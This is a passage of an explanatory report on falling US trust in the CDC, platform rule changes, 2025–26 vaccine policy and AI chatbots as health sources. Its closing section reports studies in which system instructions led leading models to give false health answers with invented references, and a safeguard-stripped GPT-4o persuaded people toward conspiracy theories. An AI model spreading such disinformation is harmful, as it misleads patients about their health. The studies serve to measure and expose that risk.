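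The timing fits, but Republicans may instead have turned against the CDC because they disliked closed businesses and schools, with Trump following his voters rather than leading them. The New Hampshire survey also covered only one small state, and its question offered no middle option between trusting and being unsure, which probably made the fall look steeper than in KFF's national polls. Canadian conservatives, however, broadly accepted restrictions while their party leaders did. In Brazil, Nicolás Ajzenman and colleagues found that people in areas that had voted for President Jair Bolsonaro stayed home less after he publicly dismissed distancing in March 2020.

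Some of the distrust was older than the pandemic. *Follow the scientists?* describes the pandemic as accelerating an erosion of scientific authority that had already begun. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports, from surveys going back to 1973, that confidence in the scientific community had been stable for decades overall but had declined among conservatives. Surveys during the 2016 Zika epidemic found that 72% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats trusted science agencies such as the CDC for information about the virus. This lower trust made Republicans easier to turn against the CDC, but in 2019, with Trump in office, they rated the agency higher than Democrats did.

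The Gallup figures help separate distrust of the CDC itself from a general loss of faith in government. Between 2019 and 2021, Republicans' ratings of the CDC fell by 57 points. Their ratings of 12 other federal agencies fell by an average of about 22 points, largely because a Democrat had become president. The change of president can therefore account for roughly two-fifths of the CDC's loss among Republicans. Independents' ratings fell by 28 points for the CDC and about 13 for the other agencies.

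Independents' loss of trust is the best evidence that mistakes mattered, because loyalty to Trump does not explain it well. But many people who call themselves independent lean towards one party. Gallup's two surveys were also more than two years apart, so they cannot show which event reduced independents' trust.

An earlier case suggests that an agency's ratings can recover from a health scare when the parties are less divided over it. In 2014 two nurses in Dallas caught Ebola from a patient, and critics blamed the CDC's guidance. Gallup's *Americans' Ratings of CDC Down After Ebola Crisis* reports that approval of the agency fell from 60% to 50%, while ratings of the other eight agencies did not fall. Three years later, approval of the CDC was 66%. It did not recover in this way after COVID-19, staying at 40% or 41% in Gallup's polls from 2021 to 2024.

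At most a few points of Pew's second large drop, from 60% in August 2021 to 50% in January 2022, seem specific to the CDC. The agency's decision in late December to halve the recommended isolation period for infected people, from ten days to five, may explain some of the drop. But workplace vaccine requirements and the Omicron variant came in the same months, and other officials' ratings also fell, by 7 points for Biden and local elected officials and by 4 for state elected officials.

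### The reasons people gave

In February 2022 SteelFisher and colleagues surveyed 4,208 adults and asked those who trusted an agency less than "a great deal" why. For the CDC, 74% gave political influence on its recommendations as a major reason, 73% said it had made too many conflicting recommendations, and 60% mentioned influence from private companies. Only 35% said it had not done enough to stop the virus. Among people with no trust at all, 76% said its restrictive recommendations had gone too far.

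These answers support the explanation that agency errors reduced trust, especially the complaint about conflicting advice. People who trusted the CDC a great deal also cared more about how it reached its advice than about results. Among them, 94% said it followed valid research, but only 49% said its success in controlling the virus was a major reason for their trust.

Still, people do not always know their own motives. Few would say they distrust the CDC because a politician told them to or because they saw a misleading post, and respondents could choose only from a prepared list. "Political influence" is also ambiguous, since a Democrat might have meant pressure from Trump and a Republican pressure from Biden, and the researchers did not break down the answers by party. Some of the researchers worked for the CDC, though respondents did not know that the agency was involved.

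Party also affected how people interpreted changes in advice. In an early 2022 poll summarised by the newsletter theSkimm, 72% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans thought the changes made sense. Overall, 57% of Americans said that shifting guidance made them feel officials were holding back information. Whether an agency looks competent or dishonest when it updates its advice on new evidence probably depends on whether people already trust it.

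### Whether admitting uncertainty would have helped

Officials often avoided expressing doubt because they feared it would weaken compliance. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran survey experiments in which more than 6,000 Americans read about forecasts of the pandemic. Playing down the uncertainty raised support for using the forecasts in the short term, but support could fall when the forecasts later changed. Much the same happened with the mask advice.

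Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested messages about vaccines on large samples of Danes and Americans. Describing a vaccine's drawbacks openly made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance reduced trust without making people more willing. Honesty therefore makes it harder for an agency to get people to act quickly, but makes them more likely to believe its later messages.

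The benefits may be small once people have taken sides. *The Effects of Source Cues and Issue Frames During COVID-19*, an experiment from two months into the crisis, varied who delivered a health message and how it framed the issue, and found no effect of either. The researchers doubted that health messages could overcome what people were hearing from politicians and the media. None of these experiments followed people for long, so they cannot show how much Americans would have trusted the CDC in 2022 if it had been franker in 2020.

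### Platforms

Hostile content about health agencies was common on social media, and platforms might have reduced trust by repeatedly showing it to people. People who saw more of it trusted the agencies less, but those who already distrusted the agencies may have been more likely to seek it out. The closest thing to a direct test is a set of experiments that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 election.

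In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues recruited more than 23,000 consenting Facebook users and gave a randomly chosen group of them a chronological feed instead of the ranked one for about three months. They ran a similar experiment on Instagram. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. In a second Facebook experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which cut the amount of political news they saw. In another, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of these changes had a detectable effect on how polarised people's political attitudes were.

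These are strong experiments, with thousands of people using real feeds over several weeks. They are evidence against the idea that the ranking of posts was quickly driving Americans apart in late 2020, but weaker evidence against a slow effect on trust in the CDC. The researchers measured political attitudes, not trust in health agencies, and most participants had been using the platforms for years. Changing one person's feed also leaves everyone else's unchanged, including those of their friends and the politicians and journalists they follow. Other academics later pointed out that Facebook had temporarily changed its ordinary ranking around the election to reduce misinformation, so the comparison group was not seeing the usual feed.

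Comparing countries avoids some of these problems. Most Danes use Facebook, yet their trust in their health authorities remained high. In April 2021 Denmark became the first country to stop using AstraZeneca's vaccine altogether, because of rare blood clots, and its officials explained the decision publicly. By September, when the government lifted its last restrictions, more than 80% of people aged 12 or over had taken a vaccine. The Wellcome Trust's worldwide surveys found that the share of people who trusted scientists "a lot" rose from about 34% in 2018 to 43% in 2020, while social media use was also growing.

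As with vaccination in Britain and Canada, heavy use of platforms alone did not destroy trust in Denmark. But Danes and Americans see different content on the same app. A platform that passes on what people already want to share would do little damage in Denmark and a good deal in the United States, where party leaders were attacking the agencies, though nobody has measured that difference.

Pew's ratings of hospitals also count against a simple version of the claim that social media caused the fall in trust. Hospitals faced many hostile rumours, including claims that they invented COVID-19 deaths for money. Yet 80% of Americans rated their local hospitals' response as excellent or good in May 2022, down from 89% two years earlier. Over the same period, the share who gave public health officials those ratings fell from 72% to 52%. People could check rumours about a hospital against their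 own experience or a neighbour's, but most had never dealt with the CDC.

### Trust and infections

The strongest evidence that trust matters in a pandemic comes from a study of 177 countries by Thomas Bollyky and colleagues, published in the *Lancet* in 2022. They estimated infections up to the end of September 2021, including those that tests had missed, and adjusted for differences such as age and wealth. Countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections, and higher vaccine uptake where vaccines were widely available. Official scores for pandemic preparedness did not predict which countries did well, and the United States had ranked first on the best-known index in 2019.

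The researchers calculated that, if the relationship is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13% (interval 6% to 18%). Raising trust between people to Denmark's level would have reduced them by about 40% (24% to 51%).

That calculation depends on a large assumption, because a competent, honest government tends both to earn trust and to control an epidemic, so trust may partly be a sign of good government. The figures also measure trust in governments and fellow citizens, not in health agencies. The larger effect was for trust between people, which in the United States had been falling since the 1970s, long before social media platforms existed. A country could have an admired health agency and still do badly if its citizens did not expect their neighbours to cooperate.

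### How the causes feed each other

The agencies' mistakes and party politics overlapped as causes, because politicians produced some of the mistakes. In 2020 Trump's appointees delayed the CDC's advice on reopening and pressed for changes to its scientific reports. That August the agency suddenly advised that people without symptoms might not need a test even after contact with an infected person, then reversed this within a month. The Washington Times (2022) describes falling morale as the administration sidelined CDC officials. In the KFF poll from September 2020, 42% of Americans thought, with some reason, that the CDC was paying too much attention to politics.

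Platforms then kept the mistakes in circulation. In a television interview in March 2020, Fauci said there was "no reason to be walking around with a mask". The clip was still spreading on Facebook months after the advice had changed. Fact-checkers could add that it was old, but they could not call it fake. The same was true of Walensky's and Biden's remarks about vaccines. Like the accurate but alarming headlines that discouraged vaccination, such clips were hard to moderate because they were real. They were also more persuasive than an invented quotation because anyone who doubted them could look them up. When Facebook banned the claim that the virus was man-made and then had to allow it, the ban became another real mistake that people could check and share.

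Politicians who want to discredit an agency benefit most from its genuine errors, and their attacks make those errors more damaging to the agency. This is probably why a mistake such as the mask reversal seems to have had little effect on trust in April 2020 but later became a standard argument against the CDC. The attacks also give officials a motive to hide their doubts, since opponents may use any admission against them. Petersen's experiments suggest that hiding doubts reduces trust in officials over time.

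## Platforms loosen their rules and agencies change course, 2022 to 2026

In 2020 and 2021 platforms relied on health agencies to tell them which claims were false. Platforms have since stopped enforcing most of their rules on health claims, and in 2025 one of America's best-known opponents of vaccines took charge of the CDC and the FDA.

### Platforms step back

Twitter was the first platform to loosen its policies. In November 2022 it dropped its COVID-19 rules, under which it had suspended more than 11,000 accounts, and Musk soon began letting banned users return.

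Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals sued the Biden administration, arguing that officials had forced platforms to censor them. The individuals included Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, two academics who had opposed lockdowns. In June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own judgement, had caused the removals or were likely to cause more. The Court therefore did not decide whether the White House had acted unlawfully. That August Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Congress that officials had "repeatedly pressured" his company over COVID-19 posts. He said he regretted not objecting more openly but accepted that the decisions had been Meta's.

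On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. Zuckerberg called the fact-checkers politically biased, and the company estimated that one or two in ten of its removals might have been mistakes. Unlike a fact-checker's rating, a note does not lower a post's ranking.

YouTube had dropped its separate COVID-19 rules by the end of 2024. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told Congress that people banned under the old rules would get a chance to return to the platform, and the next month YouTube began letting some of them apply for new channels.

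No study has measured how these decisions affected vaccination. X made such a study harder in 2023 by ending researchers' free access to its data. One indirect clue is that trust in the CDC's advice held steady in Harvard's polls from early 2022 to March 2025, although Twitter dropped its COVID-19 misinformation rules during that time. The polls show no clear sign of a large effect, though a national average could hide an effect on a small group.

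### Notes written by users

X's system, Community Notes, lets volunteers write a note on a misleading post and rate one another's notes. Counting votes would let the larger political camp win, so the software looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It models each rating as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the average rating and iᵤ is how generous the rater is. The term fᵤfₙ measures how well the rater's viewpoint, estimated from past ratings, matches the note's slant. The remaining term, iₙ, is how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. The note appears publicly only if iₙ is above about 0.4. Meta built its own system on the same published code.

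Published notes are usually accurate. John Ayers and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego checked 205 published notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the system's first year of worldwide use and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. But most notes are never published. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas counted about 1.7 million notes up to early 2025 and found that more than 90% had not appeared. A system that requires agreement across political camps will probably fail most often on subjects that divide those camps, as vaccines now do.

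The notes are also slow. Bloomberg studied false posts about the Israel-Hamas war in 2023 and found that a note typically took more than seven hours to appear. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated that a note cuts later reposts by nearly half but reposts over the post's whole life by only about 12%, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the sharing happens before the note appears. Fact-checkers were often slow too, but each of their ratings also covered copies of the post.

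### New leaders at the health agencies

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the founder of Children's Health Defense, ran for president in 2023 and 2024, then withdrew and endorsed Trump. The Senate confirmed him as health secretary in February 2025 by 52 votes to 48.

That June he dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the outside experts who advise the CDC on vaccines, and chose their replacements. He said he wanted to "re-establish public confidence" in vaccine science, according to PhillyVoice, and he accused the former members of conflicts of interest. One of the new committee's first votes, according to TechTarget, was against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a rarely used mercury-based preservative. Critics said the vote protected nobody from any real danger and might make people more suspicious of vaccines.

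In November 2025 the CDC changed its web page on vaccines and autism, which had stated that vaccines do not cause autism. The agency now called that statement "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. No study can rule out every possible link, so the same objection could apply to almost any medicine. Jessica Steier, a public health scientist quoted by PhillyVoice, counted at least 43 high-quality studies, covering nearly 6 million people, that found no connection.

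In January 2026 the CDC cut its routine childhood vaccine recommendations from 17 diseases to 11. It recommended the other vaccines, including those against flu, hepatitis B and rotavirus, only for high-risk groups or left the decision to parents and doctors. A federal judge blocked the cut in March because the CDC had not consulted its advisory committee, according to Mosbergen (2026), *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*. The judge also suspended Kennedy's appointments to the committee, which has been unable to meet. When the government appealed in October, the appeals judges seemed doubtful about parts of the judge's order, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

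Trump tried another approach on 10 August 2026, issuing an executive order that set out "Gold Standard" recommendations covering the same 11 diseases. The order also called for splitting the MMR vaccine into three shots, as Andrew Wakefield had in 1998, and for giving all childhood vaccines at separate visits where possible.

The White House's *DELIVERING GOLD STANDARD CHILDHOOD VACCINE RECOMMENDATIONS FOR AMERICANS* (2026) argues that the United States recommends more childhood vaccines than any comparable country, and more than twice as many doses as some European ones. It adds that most of those countries achieve high uptake through trust and education rather than school requirements, and that parents should have more choice.

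European countries with good health systems differ over vaccines such as the one against chickenpox. A vaccine's value depends on how common the disease is and how reliably doctors find the people at risk, so a short schedule that suits Denmark may not suit a country where many people lack regular care. KFF (2026) argued that the January cut itself made the United States an outlier among its peers.

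The objections to the rest of the order are stronger. Andrew Racine, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, said there was no new evidence to justify significant changes. According to the Associated Press's *Trump signs order calling for spacing out childhood vaccines* (2026), separate visits leave children unprotected for longer, and no separate measles, mumps or rubella vaccine is available in the United States. Gray (2026) reported in *Trump's vaccine executive order draws bipartisan criticism, pushback from doctors* that some Republican lawmakers also objected.

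The order has little direct legal force. According to Mosbergen, the official schedule in August was still the one from July 2025. Parents could therefore read one set of recommendations on the schedule and hear another from the president.

### The break in trust

A few weeks after Kennedy took office, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health polled people on their trust in the CDC's health recommendations. When it repeated the poll a year later, in spring 2026, trust had fallen from 77% to 50%, and the share of people who trusted the recommendations "a great deal" had fallen from 38% to 12%. PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* reports that Gillian SteelFisher, who directs Harvard's polling, said such trust had not fallen so far so quickly before.

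| Share who trust the CDC | Harvard, spring 2025 | Harvard, spring 2026 | KFF, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 77% | 50% | 47% |
| Democrats | 92% | 34% | 55% |
| Independents | 77% | 47% | 46% |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% | 43% |

About half of Americans trust the CDC in both polls, but Republicans are far more trusting than Democrats in Harvard's, while Democrats are still ahead in KFF's. Harvard asked about the CDC's recommendations to improve health in general, and KFF asked whether it provides reliable information on vaccines. Democrats may have thought of Kennedy when they heard "recommendations", and Republicans may like the agency's new leaders while still doubting what it tells them about vaccines. The Harvard poll also came two months later. Republican trust rose by only 4 points in Harvard's poll, which could be chance. In KFF's it fell from 51% in April 2025 to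 43% in January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary* (2026).

Kennedy had predicted that the shorter schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". Among people who had heard about the change, KFF found that 53% trusted federal health agencies less because of it and 14% trusted them more. Even supporters of his "Make America Healthy Again" movement were evenly split. KFF also found that trust among Democrats fell from 88% in September 2023 to 64% in September 2025 and 55% in January 2026.

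Some of this fall must reflect Democrats' dislike of the Trump administration, but most Democrats trusted the CDC in 2020, when Trump was also president. The public also distinguished between agencies. In Harvard's polls, trust in local health departments fell only from 82% to 70%, and trust in state departments from 80% to 66%.

### Vaccination and measles

Vaccine uptake has fallen much less than trust in the CDC. *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026) reports that 92.4% of kindergartners had received MMR in the 2025–26 school year, down from 95.2% in 2019–20, leaving about 280,000 kindergartners at risk. KFF's *Kindergarten Routine Vaccination Rates Continue to Decline* (2026) reports that over three-quarters of states were below the 95% target and that exemptions from school requirements reached a record high.

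Nearly all of that decline came before Kennedy's changes. The CDC put coverage at 92.5% in 2024–25, and most children who started kindergarten in autumn 2025 had been due for their first dose in 2020 or 2021. Missed appointments during the pandemic, rising exemptions and distrust of vaccines may have contributed, but researchers have not established how much each did. Any effect of the new leadership on toddler vaccination will not appear in the kindergarten figures until about 2030.

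By 3 December 2026 the United States had confirmed 6,943 measles cases, three times the total for 2025 and the most since 1991, according to Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026). About 97% of patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status, and 775 went to hospital. The CDC counts 12 deaths in 2026, while state health departments count at least 15. On 17 November the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the measles elimination status that the United States had held since 2000.

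Canada, where Kennedy had no role in health policy, lost the same status in 2025. A large outbreak in Texas also began just before he took office, so the whole resurgence can't be attributed to him, though he may have made it harder to stop. Harvard's polls show that the share of Americans who think childhood vaccines are "very safe" fell from 63% to 57% in a year, though it had been 54% in 2019. In October, KFF (2026) reported that about half of parents wrongly believed that spacing vaccines out is healthier for children, though they may have believed it before Trump's order endorsed the idea.

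### How far the pandemic made this possible

A misleading post can lead someone who sees it to skip a vaccination. The events of 2025 suggest another route to harm, in which a movement that grew partly online helps one of its leaders gain control of a health agency. The agency then changes its advice to everyone, including people who never saw the movement's posts. Mbeki's beliefs about AIDS did damage in a similar way in South Africa. Estimates based on views and persuasion, such as the 3 million lost vaccinations that Jennifer Allen and her co-authors attributed to Facebook links, leave out this route.

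The best clue to the pandemic's role is that Trump and Kennedy had tried something similar before it and failed. Trump was linking vaccines to autism on Twitter by 2012, and in January 2017 Kennedy said that Trump had asked him to lead a commission on vaccine safety. The commission was never formed. In 2025, with much the same views, they replaced the CDC's vaccine advisers within months of taking office.

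Two of the changes in between came from the pandemic. Kennedy's organisation, Children's Health Defense, had grown, taking in $23.5 million in 2022, about eight times its income in the year before the pandemic, according to the Washington Post. Republicans had also stopped trusting the CDC, so a Republican senator had little to gain with voters by defending it. Drew Altman, president of KFF, blames "the wars over COVID, science, and vaccines" for leaving the country without a trusted national voice on vaccines, in KFF's *Trust and Confidence in the CDC Remain at Low Point* (2026).

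But other things changed too. Trump chose more loyal officials in his second term and owed Kennedy something for his endorsement. Kennedy was polling at only about 5% when he withdrew, and voters in 2024 cared far more about prices and immigration than about vaccines. There was no mass demand for the new policy either, as 58% of Americans in Harvard's poll opposed a shorter childhood schedule and 77% thought schools should require vaccination. Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 percentage points, a margin small enough that almost any group of his supporters can claim to have been decisive.

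The platforms' part in Kennedy's rise is harder still to judge. Instagram banned him in February 2021, and YouTube and Facebook later removed his organisation, whose income kept growing. The bans may have cost him followers or brought him publicity and sympathy. Instagram restored his account in June 2023 because he was running for president. KFF (2026) found that people who regularly use social media or AI for health information are more likely to believe vaccine myths, but self-selection could explain this. The pandemic probably made Kennedy's appointment a good deal easier. The evidence that platforms did is much weaker, and nobody has tested either claim directly.

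The fall in trust that followed is also hard to attribute to platforms, because it was concentrated among Democrats, who see less vaccine-skeptical content and are less receptive to it.

### When low trust is reasonable

Most research on the infodemic treats falling trust in health agencies as damage. That makes sense only if the agencies deserve to be trusted.

Most people cannot check the evidence on a vaccine themselves, so an agency's warning is useful to them only if the agency would be much less likely to issue it about a safe vaccine. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 5% chance that a vaccine has a serious hidden risk. If the agency would warn in 95% of cases where the risk was real and 5% of cases where it was not, a warning should raise the parent's estimate to 50%. If the agency's leaders already believed the vaccine was dangerous and would warn in 80% of cases where it was safe,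 the estimate should rise only to about 6%, and the parent would be right to ignore most of what the agency says on the subject.

The CDC reworded its page on autism after the leadership changed, without a new study to justify the new wording. In Harvard's 2026 poll, 68% of Americans were concerned that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health recommendations, and the autism page is a good reason for that concern.

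Republicans who distrusted the CDC in 2021 could make a similar argument, since they thought its advice served the Biden administration. Their case had some merit because officials oversold the vaccines, but it was weaker because the agency's advice mostly followed published evidence and changed when the evidence did.

Many people seem to have moved their trust to other sources rather than given it up. CIDRAP's *Americans increasingly trust career scientists, not leaders, at CDC, NIH, and FDA* reports an Annenberg poll in which 77% were confident in the American Academy of Pediatrics' recommendations. Nearly four times as many would accept the Academy's advice as the CDC's on vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B. The number of states departing from the federal childhood vaccine recommendations also rose, from 9 in September 2025 to 25 in February 2026, most of them Democratic (KFF, 2026).

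Moving trust this way protects people from bad advice, but it has drawbacks. A paediatricians' association cannot run a national laboratory network or trace an outbreak across state borders. People may also stop listening to the CDC when it is right. For example, it still recommends two doses of MMR, which are 97% effective against measles.

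## Conversational AI as a source of health information, 2023 to 2026

In 2020, someone with a worrying symptom could search the web, scroll through social media or wait for a doctor. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they have also been able to ask conversational AI, a chatbot that answers questions. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce language. They might repair some of what went wrong during COVID-19, because they can respond to a person's particular worry in plain language at any hour. But they can argue patiently for false claims as well as true ones.

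### Use and accuracy

About a third of American adults used AI for health information or advice as of March 2026, according to a KFF poll cited in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Of these users, 65% said a major reason was wanting a quick answer, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. A West Health-Gallup survey of about 5,600 people found a lower share, one in four, according to *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026).

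In a 2024 KFF poll, 17% of adults said they used chatbots for health information at least once a month, but 56% of people who used AI were not confident that the chatbots' health information was accurate. Someone can doubt a chatbot and still ask it, especially if a doctor is expensive or far away.

Chatbots matter at least as much in poorer countries. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found personal health data in 21% of the conversations. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT called ChatGPT Health in January 2026, according to Perrone, in *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot*.

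HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers judged nearly half of chatbots' answers to be flawed or incomplete, and 19.6% to be "highly problematic". According to Newsday, they put 50 questions to five popular chatbots on subjects that attract misinformation. The chatbots did worst on nutrition and athletic performance and best on vaccines and cancer, probably because there is more good research on those subjects. In a separate study in a *Lancet* journal, the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of fabricated medical claims as true, and the worst accepted more than half. Companies have since replaced many of the models in both studies.

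A better model might still give bad advice if people leave out important facts. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* summarises an experiment in which volunteers described a medical scenario to a chatbot. They reached the right diagnosis 34% of the time, no better than people using a search engine. The same chatbots identified the condition about 95% of the time when researchers gave them the full scenario.

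Real conversations are probably messier than either kind of test. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 15,555 health conversations that people in four countries had with ChatGPT, and rated about one in five as high-risk when judging the answers in isolation. None of these studies measured how often doctors, relatives or leaflets would have misled the same people. Only the diagnosis experiment compared chatbots with an alternative, and the chatbots did about as well.

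### Arguing with conspiracy theories

The most encouraging evidence comes from an experiment that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, addressing the person's own evidence. A control group talked to the model about something else.

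Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and roughly a quarter of the believers no longer thought it more likely true than false. The effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged one misleading and none false.

Later experiments suggest that the effect came mostly from the evidence the chatbot presented. The effect largely disappeared when researchers told the model not to use facts, but it persisted when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The chatbot's advantage over a doctor may simply be that it can reply specifically to almost any obscure claim within seconds.

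The comparison group didn't read a good article about their theory, so the experiment cannot show that people needed a conversation. Participants had also agreed to discuss their beliefs in return for payment, whereas someone who is sure the authorities are lying may never ask a chatbot to check that belief, or may ask only for supporting material.

### From intentions to vaccinations

In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could raise actual uptake of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine. HPV causes almost all cervical cancer, but most Chinese families have to pay for the vaccine. The study included 2,671 parents of girls in 180 Chinese school classes. Parents in half of the classes, chosen at random, could use the chatbot for two weeks, while the others saw only the usual local promotion.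 By the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others.

Most of these were bookings. Only 17 girls (1.3%) in the chatbot group had received the vaccine, compared with one girl in the other group. Nobody knows how many of the rest kept their appointments.

During the two weeks, 49% of the parents who had the chatbot consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others. The chatbot did not make parents more willing to vaccinate their daughters. The willing share fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it. But more than 70% of parents had been willing at the start and few had done anything about it, and the chatbot seems to have prompted some of them to act. A text message with a booking link might have worked as well, but the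 trial did not test one.

In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) used a tougher comparison. Their 1,297 participants were parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children were eligible for the HPV vaccine but, as far as the parents knew, had not received it. Some read official health information and others used a chatbot, in both cases for at least three minutes. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to encourage vaccination and given it each parent's main reason for holding back. One version gave long replies and another gave short ones. A control group received neither the information nor the chatbot.

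Immediately afterwards, the official material raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating by 0.53 standard deviations, the longer chatbot by 0.48 and the shorter one by 0.33. After 45 days, only the official material still had an effect, at 0.17 standard deviations. No group reported more vaccinations than the control group, though 45 days is a short time to arrange a vaccination and the trial was too small to detect a modest increase. About 11% of parents assigned to a chatbot started the session but dropped out before answering the main question, compared with 3% of those assigned to the official material.

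The study appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in June 2026. Its senior author, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test."

A larger American trial gave a similar result. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* recruited 7,368 people in October 2025 who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. On a scale from 0 to 100, a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo raised intentions to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points and a daughter by 7.7. A CDC brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5 points, and the differences between chatbot and brochure could easily be due to chance. The chatbot produced more changes of over 30 points, so it may suit a minority of people particularly well.

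Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, tested a longer programme on 177 adults in Hong Kong who had refused a COVID-19 vaccine or taken one only because it was required. Over five weeks, half worked through lessons with a chatbot that used motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which people talk through their own reasons for changing. The rest received links to government websites. Hesitancy, the main outcome, did not differ significantly between the groups. The chatbot group did report greater readiness to take a vaccine and more trust in government vaccine information. These were secondary measures in a small trial, each with a p-value of 0.04, so the results are promising but uncertain.

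A trial on bowel cancer screening suggests that a chatbot conversation may be no more persuasive than a single AI-written message. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) gave 915 Americans who had never been screened a chatbot, a single AI-written message, a leaflet by experts or an unrelated story. The chatbot and the single message both raised intentions to take a stool test by about 13 points, compared with 7.5 for the leaflet. People spent three minutes longer with the chatbot, with no detectable added benefit.

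| Trial | Compared with | Attitudes and intentions | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPV vaccine, China | Usual local promotion | No difference in willingness | 7.1% against 1.8%, mostly bookings |
| HPV vaccine, three countries | Official material | No better at first, and no effect left after 45 days | No increase in any group |
| HPV vaccine, United States | CDC brochure | No significant difference | Not measured |
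| COVID-19 vaccine, Hong Kong | Links to government websites | No difference in hesitancy; more readiness and trust | Not measured |
| Bowel cancer screening, United States | Leaflet by experts | Better for stool tests, not for colonoscopy | Not measured |

Adverts for COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook and YouTube also changed opinions more easily than uptake. Chatbots may do more for uptake when they are part of a health service. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues cite two other Chinese trials, in which older, partly scripted chatbots increased pneumonia vaccination among older people and HIV self-testing. Both chatbots worked alongside staff or services that could act on the person's decision.

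### Persuasion against accuracy

Researchers in these trials told the chatbots to promote something true and useful, but chatbots can also be told to spread false information. In 2025 Natansh Modi and colleagues reported in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that they had used the hidden instructions that developers can set to tell five leading models to answer health questions falsely, in a scientific tone and with invented references. Of 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. Four of the models complied every time, and the fifth, Anthropic's Claude, did so 40% of the time.

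That experiment shows how easily someone could have built a deceptive health chatbot with the models of the time, but not whether many people would use one. Anyone running such a chatbot has to attract users, just as Fazze needed an audience when it tried to pay influencers to attack Pfizer's vaccine.

A chatbot that argues for false claims can persuade the people it reaches. In experiments that Costello and colleagues reported in 2026, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that argued for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it. The ordinary version was nearly as good at promoting the theories. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting them, and a corrective conversation afterwards reversed the increase in belief.

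AI models can also become less accurate without anyone intending to deceive. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models try to change the views of nearly 77,000 British adults on 707 political questions, then used AI to check more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Models were most persuasive when their replies included many factual claims, but the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on giving information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

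The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to use misleading claims, it made more errors but was no more convincing. More likely, a model asked for a lot of facts runs out of good ones and starts to supply poor ones.

In the American HPV trial, an independent AI model checked 15,559 claims that the chatbot made to parents and judged 0.4% of them medically inaccurate. The error rate may have been low because there are plenty of true facts in favour of the HPV vaccine, so a chatbot can be persuasive without straying from them. If the evidence for a policy is thin, as it was for many distancing rules in 2020, a chatbot that an agency tells to persuade people may make claims that go beyond what anyone knows. Officials overpromised on COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, and a chatbot told to promote a policy could do the same in millions of separate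 conversations.

### Where the answers come from

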